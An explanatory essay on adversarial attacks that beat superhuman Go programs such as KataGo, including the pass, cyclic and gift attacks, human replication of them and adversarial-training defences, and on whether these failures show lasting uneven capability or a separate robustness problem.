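# Exploitable blind spots in superhuman AI systems, and whether they show that uneven ability persists

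## The question and the ideas it needs

Some AI systems perform a task better than any human and still lose to tricks that a novice would see through. The best-known case is in the board game Go. KataGo, an open-source program that the computer scientist David Wu published in 2019, is far stronger than any professional player. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it, and this opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The opponent plays Go badly enough that most amateurs beat it, though KataGo would easily beat those same amateurs. Game theorists call such results non-transitive, meaning that A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A.

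Researchers had known about a similar weakness in image classifiers for nearly a decade before the Go result, as Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) recall in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*. Static too faint for a person to notice can make a classifier give a wrong answer. Even KataGo, a capable system by any ordinary standard, had the kind of weakness that many people had expected to disappear once systems became capable enough. Wu, in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, describes strong Go programs as "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

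People disagree about what the failure shows. It may show a kind of gap in the program's skill at Go that people do not have and that further progress will not close. Or it may show only that nobody has yet secured the program against a determined attacker, which is a different problem from making it play well.

### Uneven capability

An uneven capability profile, or jaggedness, means performing very well on some tasks while failing others that people find similar or easier. The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, a field experiment in which AI assistance helped management consultants with some realistic tasks and made their work worse on others that looked similar. Ethan Mollick, one of the co-authors, dates the phrase to 2023 in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness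 Supports Safety and Usability*, by Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), defines jaggedness relative to people, so a model whose strengths and weaknesses match the human pattern counts as smooth. It expresses each test score in standard deviations above or below the human average and measures how widely those scores spread. In its worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 above the average on competition mathematics and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles, while its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 above. The newer model's profile was smoother, though two tests only illustrate the method.

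Profiles of this kind compare one task with another, and Go is a single task. A chart comparing KataGo's ability at Go with its ability at chess or arithmetic, neither of which it can do, would show one tall peak and miss the weakness within Go. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes unevenness more locally. "Pockets" of high competence lie next to "holes" of high error, and a model that is very good on average can be unreliable at particular points. The Go and image cases concern holes of this kind.

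### As much Go as the argument needs

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move once played, but the opponent can capture them. Each player tries to surround more territory than the other, and the game ends after two passes in a row. The terms below follow the British Go Association's *How to Play*.

The empty points next to a stone, horizontally or vertically, are its liberties. Stones of one colour on adjacent points form a string and share their liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy string captures the whole string and takes it off the board. A group is several strings of one colour that lie close together.

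A player may not put a stone where it would have no liberties, unless the move captures something. This rule makes a group permanently safe, or "alive", if it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes. To capture the group, the opponent would have to fill both eyes, and filling the first is illegal. A group is dead if it cannot make two eyes and living enemy stones have cut it off. Players usually leave dead groups on the board and remove them at the end, so they have to agree on the status of stones that nobody has captured. They call this kind of judgement "life and death".

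When two opposing groups hem each other in and neither has two eyes, the players race to fill each other's liberties, and whoever finishes first captures the other group. In the simplest races, the players can predict the winner by counting liberties. If each group has four, the player to move wins, but a group with five beats a group with four regardless of who moves first. Some races end in a standoff, called seki, in which neither side can safely fill another liberty. The main attack on KataGo targets a large group that forms a ring. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe while the opponent slowly surrounds it and takes away its liberties.

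Handicap stones let players of different strength have an even game. The weaker player takes Black and starts with up to nine stones on the board, roughly one for each grade of difference. Wang and colleagues estimate that a human professional given nine stones would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or machine.

### How a Go program chooses its moves

KataGo follows the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero, a game-playing program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Given a board position, one part of the network, called the policy network, assigns a probability to each possible next move as a first guess at what to play. Another part, the value network, estimates the chance of winning from that position. In KataGo, the two parts share most of their layers.

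The search method, Monte-Carlo tree search, builds a tree of future positions one position at a time. From the current position it follows a line of moves, favouring moves that the policy network rates highly, that have turned out well so far or that it has seldom tried. When the line reaches a position not yet in the tree, the value network evaluates it, and the program adds the position and updates its estimate for every move along the line. Each such pass is called a visit, and more visits mean stronger play. Wang and colleagues estimate that the KataGo network they attacked plays at about the level of a top-100 European player with no search, and well beyond the best humans with 4,096 visits per move. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

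KataGo learned by self-play, playing a vast number of games against copies of itself. Training then adjusted the policy network towards the moves the search had preferred, and the value network towards the results of the games. Better networks strengthen the search, which then gives the networks better training targets. Gleave and colleagues point out that self-play also adjusts the difficulty automatically, because the two sides are always equally good.

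Real self-play is not guaranteed to produce a program that no opponent can exploit. It can cycle between strategies in a non-transitive game like rock-paper-scissors, and it trains the networks only on positions that arise from the program's own way of playing. Still, there were reasons to expect that this training would leave few weak points. The program faces an opponent that is trying to win in every game, and theorists have proved that idealised forms of self-play converge on unexploitable play. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo as a target partly because they expected it to be unusually hard to beat.

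### Average case, worst case and exploitability

Average-case performance is how well a system does on typical inputs or against typical opponents. Worst-case performance is how badly it can be made to do on the least favourable ones. For games, theorists measure the gap between an agent's play and perfect play with a quantity called exploitability. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, let s be the agent's strategy, t the opponent's strategy, and u(s, t) the opponent's expected winnings. Let v be what the opponent would expect to win if both sides played perfectly. Then

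exploitability(s) = [maximum over all t of u(s, t)] − v

*Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) uses this one-player form. *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2020) adds the two players' figures, and the textbook-style survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) averages them. In every version, zero means the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, a pair from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

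Rock-paper-scissors shows that a player can have a good record and still be highly exploitable. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, v is 0. Someone who always plays paper will win most games against a crowd that mostly plays rock. But the best reply, scissors, beats them every time, so their exploitability is 1, the highest possible. Someone who picks each option at random a third of the time breaks even on average against every opponent and has an exploitability of 0.

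Nobody can calculate exploitability for Go, because the maximum is over every possible opponent and the game has around 10 to the power 170 positions. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) proposes training an opponent by reinforcement learning as a stand-in for the best one. The trained opponent's winnings give a lower bound on exploitability. If the players take each colour equally often, v is 0 by symmetry, so an opponent that wins 95 games in 100 shows that exploitability is at least 0.90. A failed attack is much weaker evidence, because a better attacker may exist that nobody has trained.

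A challenger with a high win rate might simply be the better player, so the win rate alone does not establish an exploit either. To guard against this, Wang and colleagues report how much computing power the attack needed compared with the victim's own training. They also look for non-transitivity, in which a third player loses to the victim but beats the attacker. Human amateurs were the third player here. The attacking program is thus an adversarial policy, a way of playing trained to make one particular opponent fail, and it can be very weak at Go in general.

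### Altered inputs and what the attacker knows

An image classifier doesn't play against an opponent, so researchers define its worst case through changes to its input. If the model classifies an image x correctly, an adversarial example is an altered image x + d that it misclassifies, where the size of d is at most a limit e. The limit must be small enough that the correct answer, as a person would judge it, stays the same. Robust accuracy is the share of images the model still classifies correctly when an attacker can alter each one within the limit.

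A common choice is e = 8/255, where size means the largest change to any single colour value. A digital image usually stores each pixel's red, green and blue as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Under this limit, each number can move by at most 8, about 3% of the full range, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere between 112 and 128. Such changes are hard to see, but they still give the attacker many options, because a modest image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 such numbers and the attacker may set each one separately.

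In the Go attacks, the adversary only makes legal moves in turn, and the unusual positions arise through play, so these attacks have no counterpart to e.

The difficulty of an attack depends on what the attacker has access to. With white-box access, the attacker knows the network's weights and can compute, for every pixel, which direction of change pushes the model towards an error. With gray-box access, as Wang and colleagues use the term, the attacker can run the network on any input and see its outputs but cannot read the weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access. With black-box access in its extreme form, the attacker can neither read the weights nor run the network, and has to develop the attack on another system and hope that it transfers, meaning that it works on a system it was not developed against. Many papers on images also use "black-box" for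 query access. In the Go experiments, the victim is also fixed, so it does not learn from its losses while the attacker trains.

### Two readings of the same failures

On the lasting-gap reading, these failures show that highly capable systems still have real gaps in competence. KataGo, on this view, loses its ring of stones because its networks never learned a correct general rule for when such a group is safe, and the adversary merely finds that gap. Some writers on jaggedness lean this way. Morris and colleagues call jaggedness a structural property of current architectures and ways of scaling, and connect it with the "intrinsic blind spots" that Szegedy and colleagues reported in neural networks in 2013. Mollick also expects jaggedness to last, although his main example, that language models cannot learn new tasks permanently, does not involve attackers.

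On the separate-problem reading, the same failures show a lack of resistance to deliberate attack and have little bearing on ordinary competence. Perfect play at Go is out of reach, so every program must have weak spots, as Wang and colleagues grant. An attacker who can replay a frozen copy of the program for as long as the computing budget lasts has a good chance of finding one. No human champion has ever faced such a search, because nobody can copy a champion, and a champion who lost twice to the same trick would change his play before the third game. On this view, comparing programs with people makes people look more robust than they are.

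The readings overlap somewhat. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, the policy researcher Helen Toner counts the hostility of a setting among the sources of jaggedness, so by her account a system that works well with cooperative users and badly with hostile ones is already uneven. Still, the readings lead to different predictions about three things researchers can check.

One difference between the two readings is what to expect as AI systems become more capable. If gaps last, stronger systems should keep showing weaknesses that people lack, both under attack and in ordinary work, even as their average scores rise. If resistance to attack is a separate problem, ordinary errors should keep shrinking whether or not attacks become harder, and attacks should become harder mainly where developers work on resistance directly. Attackers could keep succeeding under either reading, so the trend in ordinary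 errors is better evidence for deciding between them. Mollick attributes a more optimistic possibility to Tomas Pueyo, that relative weaknesses may persist while abilities improve so much overall that even the weakest exceed the human level.

Patches offer another test. Training a system on examples of one attack may teach it the missing rule or only those examples. Under the lasting-gap reading, the system should learn only the examples, so the next attacker succeeds with a variation on the same attack. Under the separate-problem reading, a patch works like a repair in computer security. It closes one route and makes the next harder to find, and the remaining routes need not stem from a common misunderstanding.

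The two readings differ most clearly in what they predict about failures without an attacker. If the weakness is a real gap in competence, the system should sometimes fail by accident on an ordinary game or photograph, and this should happen more often as it meets more varied situations. If the weakness is only a lack of resistance to attack, such accidents should be very rare, and almost all the errors should appear where someone has searched for them.

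## Attacks that beat superhuman Go programs

### Earlier attacks on game-playing agents

Before anyone tried it on KataGo, *Adversarial Policies* (2020), by Adam Gleave and colleagues, trained opponents against a single fixed agent, using simulated humanoid robots. Most earlier attacks on agents trained by reinforcement learning had altered what the agent observed, much as attacks on image classifiers alter the image. Gleave's attacker could influence the victim only by acting as a second agent in the same simulation. Wang and colleagues, who adopted this set-up, note that the victims performed below human level and that an adversary could often win by causing small changes in the victims' movements. Failures by such agents are weak evidence about highly capable ones.

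Timbers and colleagues came closer to beating a superhuman program. Their *Approximate exploitability* proposed training an opponent as a stand-in for the best possible one. They attacked a private replica of AlphaZero and won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits per move. The replica had never played a human or KataGo, so Wang and colleagues estimated its strength from chains of results against other programs. A chain through the old program GnuGo put it among the top 300 human players, and one through AlphaGo put it slightly above Lee Sedol, the champion AlphaGo beat in 2016. It was still unclear whether an attack would work on a program that was undoubtedly superhuman.

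Other work had made KataGo play badly, but only by interfering with the board. Lan and colleagues (2022) did this, at fewer than 50 visits, by adding two moves they chose to the game. Wang and colleagues object that an attacker who can dictate moves has easier ways to win, such as making KataGo resign. Michael Dennis, one of their co-authors, had also built a position by hand in which Black wins simply by connecting two of its groups whenever White plays between them. KataGo, playing Black against a copy of itself, lost from that position 40% of the time. The position inspired Wang and colleagues' project, but nothing like it would come up in a real game.

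### Training an opponent for one victim

Wang and colleagues adapted KataGo's self-play training by replacing one side with a frozen copy of KataGo and training only the other. They trained the adversary only on positions where it was to move, because learning from KataGo's moves as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo. The adversary's network started from random weights because gray-box access ruled out copying KataGo's. A random start also made training more likely to find a weakness rather than just produce another strong Go player. The network was small and used about a fiftieth of the computation that KataGo's network needed to evaluate a position.

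The adversary also searches ahead, and its search differs from KataGo's mainly in how it predicts the opponent. Where the adversary is to move, the search follows the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + a · p(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c))

V(c) is the average estimated value, for the adversary, of the positions already searched after move c, and p(c) is the probability that the adversary's policy network gives that move. N is the number of positions searched from the current one onwards, and n(c) is the number searched after c. The constant a sets how strongly the search favours moves it has explored less.

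Where KataGo is to move, the adversary's search uses its query access to run KataGo's network on the position, then draws a reply at random according to the network's probabilities. This lets the adversary plan around the moves KataGo is likely to make, including bad ones. Ordinary self-play search would use the adversary's own network to predict the reply, but the prediction would be poor because the adversary plays nothing like KataGo. (The counts and averages in the formula leave out positions where KataGo is to move, unless the game has ended there.)

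The method models a KataGo that plays without search, so it underestimates one that searches. Wang and colleagues also tried a more faithful version that runs a full KataGo search at each of those positions. This multiplies the compute needed by the victim's number of visits, so they trained with the simpler method and used it for most of their tests, usually at 600 visits per move.

An adversary that starts as a random network loses nearly every game to KataGo, which makes it hard for the adversary to start learning. KataGo's training method helps because it includes side tasks, such as predicting who will own each point at the end, that a network can learn from even in a lost game. The team also started with weaker victims. KataGo's developers publish versions from its whole training history, so the adversary could begin with an early one and move on whenever it won more than half its games.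 In the main attack, the adversary played eleven versions without search, then the strongest version with search increased in steps up to 131,072 visits. In these later stages, it had to win 75% of its games before moving on.

### Why a weak winner points to an exploit

The team used human amateurs as the third player in its test for non-transitivity. Tony Wang, the study's first author and a Go novice, won both his games against the main adversary, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The *Human games* page on the project's website also lists his two wins over the team's earlier adversary, each by more than 250 points. The team then put the main adversary on KGS, an online Go server, for a month, where it played over 2,300 games against the public and finished at around 17 kyu, a novice rank.

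The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but the adversary loses to novices. Overall playing strength cannot explain these results, so the adversary must be winning because of something particular to KataGo. A large training budget could not explain them either, since an adversary that had simply trained for longer would also beat novices.

In the games against people, the adversary's search still used KataGo to predict its opponents' replies, so its predictions must often have been wrong. Wang and colleagues did not test whether an accurate model of its human opponents would have helped, but they doubt it would have helped much, because their adversaries often fail even against other versions of KataGo.

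The result also counts against a general theory of games from Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), who argued that games like Go become more transitive as skill rises, so that strong players can be ranked fairly reliably on one scale. If so, cycles should be a problem early in training and largely gone by the time a program reaches KataGo's level.

### The pass attack

The first weakness found through training involves the end of the game. The adversary secures one corner of the board and leaves scattered stones in the rest, which KataGo dominates. Human players would agree that these stones are dead and remove them, but the computer rules used in these games don't include that step. Under these rules, an empty area counts for a player only if no enemy stones border it. KataGo passes while the scattered stones are still on the board, the adversary passes too, and the game ends with KataGo getting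 no points for most of its apparent territory.

This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest KataGo network playing without search. It was trained for 20.4 days on a single V100, a data-centre processor, using 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

Wang and colleagues argue that the losses were not due to a misunderstanding about the rules, even though a human might well pass in the same position. They had switched off KataGo's options for following human conventions. The network also receives the rules in force as an input, and no other rule set was more common in its training. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times, and it won the three games in which it did not pass. After its last move, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% in every game and its lead at 134.5 points on average, although it was one move from losing by about 86. The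 adversary's much smaller network predicted the results almost perfectly, so the positions are not inherently hard to judge.

A small amount of search still removed most of this weakness. When KataGo used 8 visits per move, the adversary won only about 15% of games. A version of the adversary that simulated KataGo's search won 88% at 8 visits, but only 8% at 16, and it stopped working at 32. Some scripts won games against the network without search, even though they had no training. One that placed random stones around the edge won 45% of its games as White, mostly because of the points White receives for moving second. The same script won every game against an older, weaker KataGo network.

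The team added a hard-coded rule that lets KataGo pass only when all its remaining legal moves lie inside "pass-alive" territory, meaning that the surrounding stones would survive even if their owner passed on every turn. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games. The rule weakened KataGo only slightly, as the defended version won 461 of 1,000 games against the original when both used 2,048 visits.

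The defense created a new weakness in seki, a standoff in which whoever moves first loses stones. The right move is often to pass, which the defended version usually cannot do. On one example board, the original KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the defended version plays into the standoff and loses by 25.5. Wang and colleagues discovered this when another of their adversaries, trained starting from an early KataGo network, repeatedly set up such standoffs. That adversary beat the defended KataGo but lost to the original.

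### The cyclic attack

The team then repeated the procedure on the version defended against the passing attack. The new adversary found a different weakness, which the original KataGo shares. The adversary leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. The table gives the results Wang and colleagues report for this adversary at 600 visits per move.

| Version of KataGo | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
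|---|---|---|---|
| Defended | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Original | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Defended | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The results against the original version rule out side effects of the passing rule as the cause of the wins. The figures at 4,096 visits are precise, but those at a million and ten million visits rest on only 50 games each. With 36 wins in 50, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, so the drop from 82% to 72% could be chance. KataGo also ran 1,024 searches in parallel at ten million visits to finish the games in a reasonable time, which tends to weaken its play for a given number of visits. Even so, an adversary of beginner strength won most of its games against a program searching more than 16,000 times as many positions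 per move.

Training the adversary took substantial computing, at 2,223 V100-days, or about six years on a single processor. That is about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Much of it went to simulating a victim that searched deeply, and the adversary played less than 2% as many training games as KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% as much computing as KataGo, already won 94% of games against the defended KataGo at 4,096 visits.

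In this second run, the adversary found another trick that worked before it found the ring. Midway through training, it was beating a KataGo that played without search by drawing it into one huge group with few liberties and surrounding that group with small threats. KataGo would then fill one of its own last liberties to keep two parts of the group connected, and lose the whole group. This almost never worked against KataGo with 4,096 visits. The adversary later turned to rings, but it didn't set them up in a way that regularly beat KataGo with search until towards the end of training.

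Over the same period, its results against a small, early KataGo network got worse. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the games and doubted that this weak network was judging the positions any better. It played many needless defensive moves while far ahead, as human beginners do, and some happened to save the group. If he is right, the early network's weaker play partly protected it from the attack.

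### One game from start to finish

Pelrine analysed a typical game in which the defended KataGo, with 1,600 visits, played Black. The adversary, as White, played poorly from the start, and before move 10 KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90%. A strong human in Black's place would also have had a large advantage.

At move 20, the adversary began a small, square group of stones in one quarter of the board. The group was dead by ordinary standards. Elsewhere, the adversary played near the edges and let KataGo take the centre. Pelrine suspects this helps later, because KataGo is already so strong in the centre that it ignores moves there.

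From move 74, the adversary used its "dead" stones as the core of a trap. Over the next hundred moves or so, KataGo joined the stones it already had around them into a closed loop. Meanwhile, the adversary surrounded the loop from outside, leaving it caught between enemy stones on both sides.

KataGo could have escaped at any time before move 189 and would then have won by a huge margin. The saving moves were straightforward, and Pelrine thinks someone who had played for only a few months might have found one, but KataGo played elsewhere. After move 189 it could no longer save the ring, and the game continued for another 109 moves with the result settled.

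For most of such a game, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances stays above 99%, and it often collapses only one move before the capture. The adversary's estimate is less confident and changes more slowly. KataGo is therefore not taking a calculated risk with the ring, since it estimates almost no risk. The error seems to lie in how the networks count liberties around a loop.

The adversary wins and loses by large margins. Among the sample games in *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's page of game records, its wins against KataGo at ten million visits range from 89.5 to 167.5 points, and its two losses there are by 127.5 and 282.5 points. When the capture fails, the adversary loses heavily because it has already given up most of the board.

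### How far search protects KataGo

Against a fixed adversary, KataGo loses less often when it searches more. This could happen even if its judgement of rings doesn't improve, because the adversary's low-compute model of KataGo becomes less accurate as KataGo searches more, and KataGo might build fewer rings. To test its judgement directly, Pelrine took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits to an earlier version of the adversary, and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo more time on those positions. It found a winning move in five of the ten at 50,000 visits and in eight at 500,000.

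More search improves KataGo's judgement, but the adversary can partly compensate by delaying the capture, so that KataGo has to look further ahead to see the danger. When the fully trained adversary beat KataGo at ten million visits, the capture came on average 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it, compared with 6.4 moves in games against less search. The team also took five positions from games KataGo had lost at a million visits and gave it a billion visits on each, about a hundred times as many as programs typically use when playing each other in tournaments. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

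KataGo's wins against the adversary don't always show that it detected the trap. Against KataGo at a million visits, the adversary lost nine of 50 games, but in five of those it reached a winning position before making a mistake. When Wang and colleagues let it simulate KataGo's search in those five positions, it found the right move each time. With those moves, it would have won 46 of the 50 games. In ten other losses, against KataGo at 1,600 visits, the adversary had always set up a ring or something very close to one. It missed a capture in four of those games. In the other six, KataGo broke out with moves that would also have made sense as routine cleanup in a game it was winning.

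Extra search improves both KataGo's general strength and its resistance to the attack, but at very different rates. The team estimates that KataGo is already better than any human at 128 visits. At ten million visits, it still lost most of its games to the adversary.

### Other Go programs

Wang and colleagues tested whether the weakness was unique to KataGo by running the same adversary, with no further training, against two other programs at superhuman settings. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). The adversary was at a serious disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's replies, which often differed from the moves its opponents actually played.

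These win rates are high for an adversary that loses to novices, who would expect to win none of 142 games against such programs. A player who wins 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would be rated among the 250 best in the world, according to a comment by one of the study's authors on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong. Both programs are stronger than that human. The adversary won by capturing rings, so luck of some other kind does not explain its wins. Five and eight wins are too few to show which program is more vulnerable, but they are enough to show that both have the weakness.

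David Wu, KataGo's creator, reported in the same discussion that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo all badly misjudged rings in test positions. He thought the attack's lower win rates came more from its lack of training against those programs than from any real resistance. The authors also pointed to a video in which two Chinese programs, FineArt and Golaxy, misjudged such positions, though they had not confirmed this themselves. They later reported in the paper that people had used the cyclic attack successfully against FineArt, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and Sai. The video is the only evidence here about Golaxy, and a program that misjudges a position set up on the board would not necessarily lose a game from the start.

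All these programs learned by broadly the same method as KataGo, with similar networks. The results show that the fault is common to a family of programs, but they are weak evidence of how programs built differently would do.

### Winning by hand

Pelrine learned the trick from the adversary's games and used it himself, with no computer help during play. On KGS, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a bot that runs its own version of KataGo and was the strongest available on the server at the time. He captured the ring in the remaining game too, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He then gave it handicaps of three, five and nine stones and won each time. For comparison, NOWnews' *圍棋「最強AI」為何輸了？* reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won his match against KataGo 2–1 while receiving two stones.

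He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move. KataGo was running a newer network that Wu had trained for a tournament. *Human games* gives one example of each win, but no win rate. At 4,096 visits per move, he won six of nine games against Leela Zero.

His method follows the adversary's. He places a small group in the program's area and lets the program surround it with a ring of stones. Next he loosely surrounds the ring and takes away its liberties without prompting the program to defend it. He also has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game. The bot's nine extra stones made this harder, since they surrounded his inner group from the beginning. He closed the outer net at move 141, but it still had many gaps, and the bot could easily have made its stones safe inside or captured some of his. It did neither, and resigned at move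 227.

According to the LessWrong explainer, Pelrine is around sixth amateur dan, roughly the level of an international master in chess, and most readers probably could not repeat his wins. Other strong players have repeated them. Wu confirmed both the pass attack and the cyclic attack, and others in the computer Go community confirmed the cyclic one. A poster on the Chinese video site Bilibili also appears to have beaten versions of KataGo by hand after giving them nine handicap stones, according to the authors.

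Ke Jie, a Chinese professional with eight world titles who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, made a stronger claim in August 2026. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he said in a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb". In his account, researchers first set very weak programs against strong ones and then found that people could do the same. They play chaotic moves, the program passively follows along, and they wear it down, even after giving it nine stones. He added that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known of the flaw when they played. The article, which a user posted to the site's self-publishing service, gives no game records or scores to support these claims. His description fits the cyclic attack, but it leaves unclear whether the method beats the networks that KataGo's developers have since retrained against it. Nobody can check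 his claim about AlphaGo, because DeepMind never released the program.

### Whether the human or the machine won

Some readers of the LessWrong explainer objected to its claim that strong humans can beat the strongest Go programs. One commenter argued that the human had only carried out a strategy found by a machine, which used 7% to 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. The explainer's author replied that if a chess player prepared for a game against the former world champion Magnus Carlsen by having a computer find a crushing reply to one of his favourite openings, and then won with it, most people would credit the player with the win. The commenter answered that querying a simulated Carlsen millions of times would be a borderline case, and that with enough help of that kind the human would no longer be the one playing.

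The explainer's author replied that nobody can memorise a full tree of winning variations, so a person can use the computer's discovery only if it is simple enough to learn as a general idea and apply to positions that neither player has seen. Pelrine had to do this against several programs and with different handicaps. The author also doubted that Carlsen has any flaw that a generally weak player could exploit. A computer might well find weaknesses in his play, but exploiting them would probably take someone almost as good as he is.

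Who gets the credit makes little difference to what the games reveal about KataGo. The objection matters more to how people found the flaw. Professionals and enthusiasts had practised and analysed with KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before their program did. That favours the separate-problem reading, since the flaw had not become a practical problem in years of ordinary use. Pelrine's experience supports the lasting-gap reading, because he learned from the adversary a general fact about Go that the programs get wrong and a human player can understand. He could not have adapted the attack to new games and opponents if it had depended on an exact sequence of moves.

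## Attempts to make Go programs resistant

A program should be able to learn to defend against the cyclic attack if a person can learn the attack as a general idea. David Wu began training KataGo against it in December 2022. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested his defence and two of their own. The team included Pelrine, Wang and Gleave, who had worked on the original attack. The paper appeared at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2025.

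### Why Go should be easy to defend

Tseng and colleagues expected Go to be a favourable setting for building a robust system. KataGo plays so far above human level that a defence could weaken it somewhat and it would still be superhuman. An attacker can only choose among the legal moves on each turn, whereas someone altering a photograph can change every pixel. Research on image classifiers suggests that making them robust can reduce their accuracy on ordinary images. Go has no such basic conflict between robustness and strength, because it is a zero-sum game and perfect play would hold up against every opponent.

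The defenders also knew which attack they had to stop. Players understood the cyclic attack well enough to explain to novices how to avoid it, and nobody had designed KataGo to resist attacks, so there was obvious room for improvement.

The length of a Go game favours the attacker. A game lasts hundreds of moves, so even a few options on each turn lead to far more positions than any training run can cover.

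### Three measures of robustness

Robust accuracy, the usual measure for altered images, has no direct equivalent in Go, so Tseng and colleagues define robustness in three other ways.

Human robustness means that the program cannot be led into game-losing blunders that a person would avoid. In the definition, an imagined all-knowing observer picks certain moments in the game and asks a person of ordinary skill to choose the move instead. The program fails the standard if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. The observer picks the moments because the person would otherwise have to know in advance where the program goes wrong. The word "intentionally" excludes lucky habits. For example, some beginners waste moves capturing dead stones, which can spoil a trap by chance, but they drop the habit as they improve.

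Training-compute robustness is the least compute needed to train a successful attacker. At level p, success means winning at least a fraction 1 − p of games against a victim that uses a fixed amount of compute per move. The attacker may not use more compute per move than the victim. Experiments can only give upper bounds, since there may always be a way to train an attacker with less compute. At the 50% level, one upper bound is the compute used to train the victim itself, because a copy of the victim would win half its games against it. The team therefore reports an attacker's training compute as a share of the victim's.

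Inference-compute robustness is the rate at which a victim's results against an adversary improve as the victim searches more. For comparison, the team measured the same rate for each victim against a copy of itself with a fixed number of visits. If the victim needs more search to overcome a weak adversary than to overcome its own copy, search does little to correct the mistake the adversary exploits.

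### Training KataGo on cyclic positions

Wu had KataGo start some of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the adversary's games, rather than play against the adversary itself. He did this so that rings came up regularly in training and KataGo learned from how those games ended. These games made up 0.08% of the total at first, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent as players online found other arrangements of stones that caused the same error.

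Adversarial training stopped the original attack completely, but it did not stop attackers who trained against the new networks. Wang and colleagues continued training their adversary against KataGo's May 2023 network and won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. By December 2023, KataGo had received 3.3 times as much adversarial training. Tseng and colleagues trained the same adversary further against the December network and won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. They estimate that this network is superhuman at 64 visits, about a thousandth of the search it used in the 65,536-visit games.

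The adversary that beat the December network built almost the same shape inside the ring in every game, while the original adversary had varied it. The team suspects that training had taught KataGo to resist many versions of the attack, so the adversary specialised in one that still worked. Pelrine found this version hard to copy and needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December network at 512 visits. The project's page *Positional adversarial training* describes the game he won move by move. He disguised the final threat with a move that both took a liberty from the ring and threatened to cut off a valuable string of stones attached to it. KataGo lost the string, then played elsewhere when it still had one chance to save the ring.

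In February 2024, Wu added positions from this adversary to KataGo's training. The adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% against the December network to 3% against the May 2024 network. Tseng and colleagues responded with another adversary, which led KataGo to form a larger, oblong ring. This new adversary won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. On his third attempt, Pelrine reproduced the new attack against the December network at 4,096 visits.

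The second update did not increase the compute needed to find the next cyclic attack. Both adversaries started from the one that had beaten the May 2023 network. The first took 1,098 V100-days of further training and the second took only 293, and the second's win rate was still rising when the team stopped. Tseng and colleagues think the first run was slow because its training schedule was long and because it happened to find a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve. This explanation is supported by the larger-ring adversary's 35% win rate against the December network at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the adversary trained specifically to beat that network.

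### The gift attack

One of the adversaries that Tseng and colleagues trained against the December 2023 network exploited a weakness that does not involve rings. It won 91% of games at 512 visits and was trained with 6% as much compute as the victim.

The attack depends on the positional superko rule, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo adds a stone next to one of its own, which lets the adversary capture both. KataGo would normally capture one stone in return, but the rule forbids this because it would recreate the position from before KataGo added the stone. If the adversary has prepared the area well, it gains an eye, and a large group that was dead becomes permanently safe.

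In one sample game, KataGo estimated its winning chances at 98% by move 24. It first offered two stones at move 206, which did no harm. At move 344 it offered two more, which revived an entire enemy group, and at move 366 it made the same mistake on the other side of the board and lost its lead. Offering the stones gains nothing even if the superko rule is ignored. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves the rule forbids.

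Wu later found that older KataGo networks also misjudge these positions, so the training against rings probably did not create the flaw. After he added examples to KataGo's training, the adversary won none of its 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. Even without retraining, the attack's success rate drops sharply once the December network uses more than 1,024 visits.

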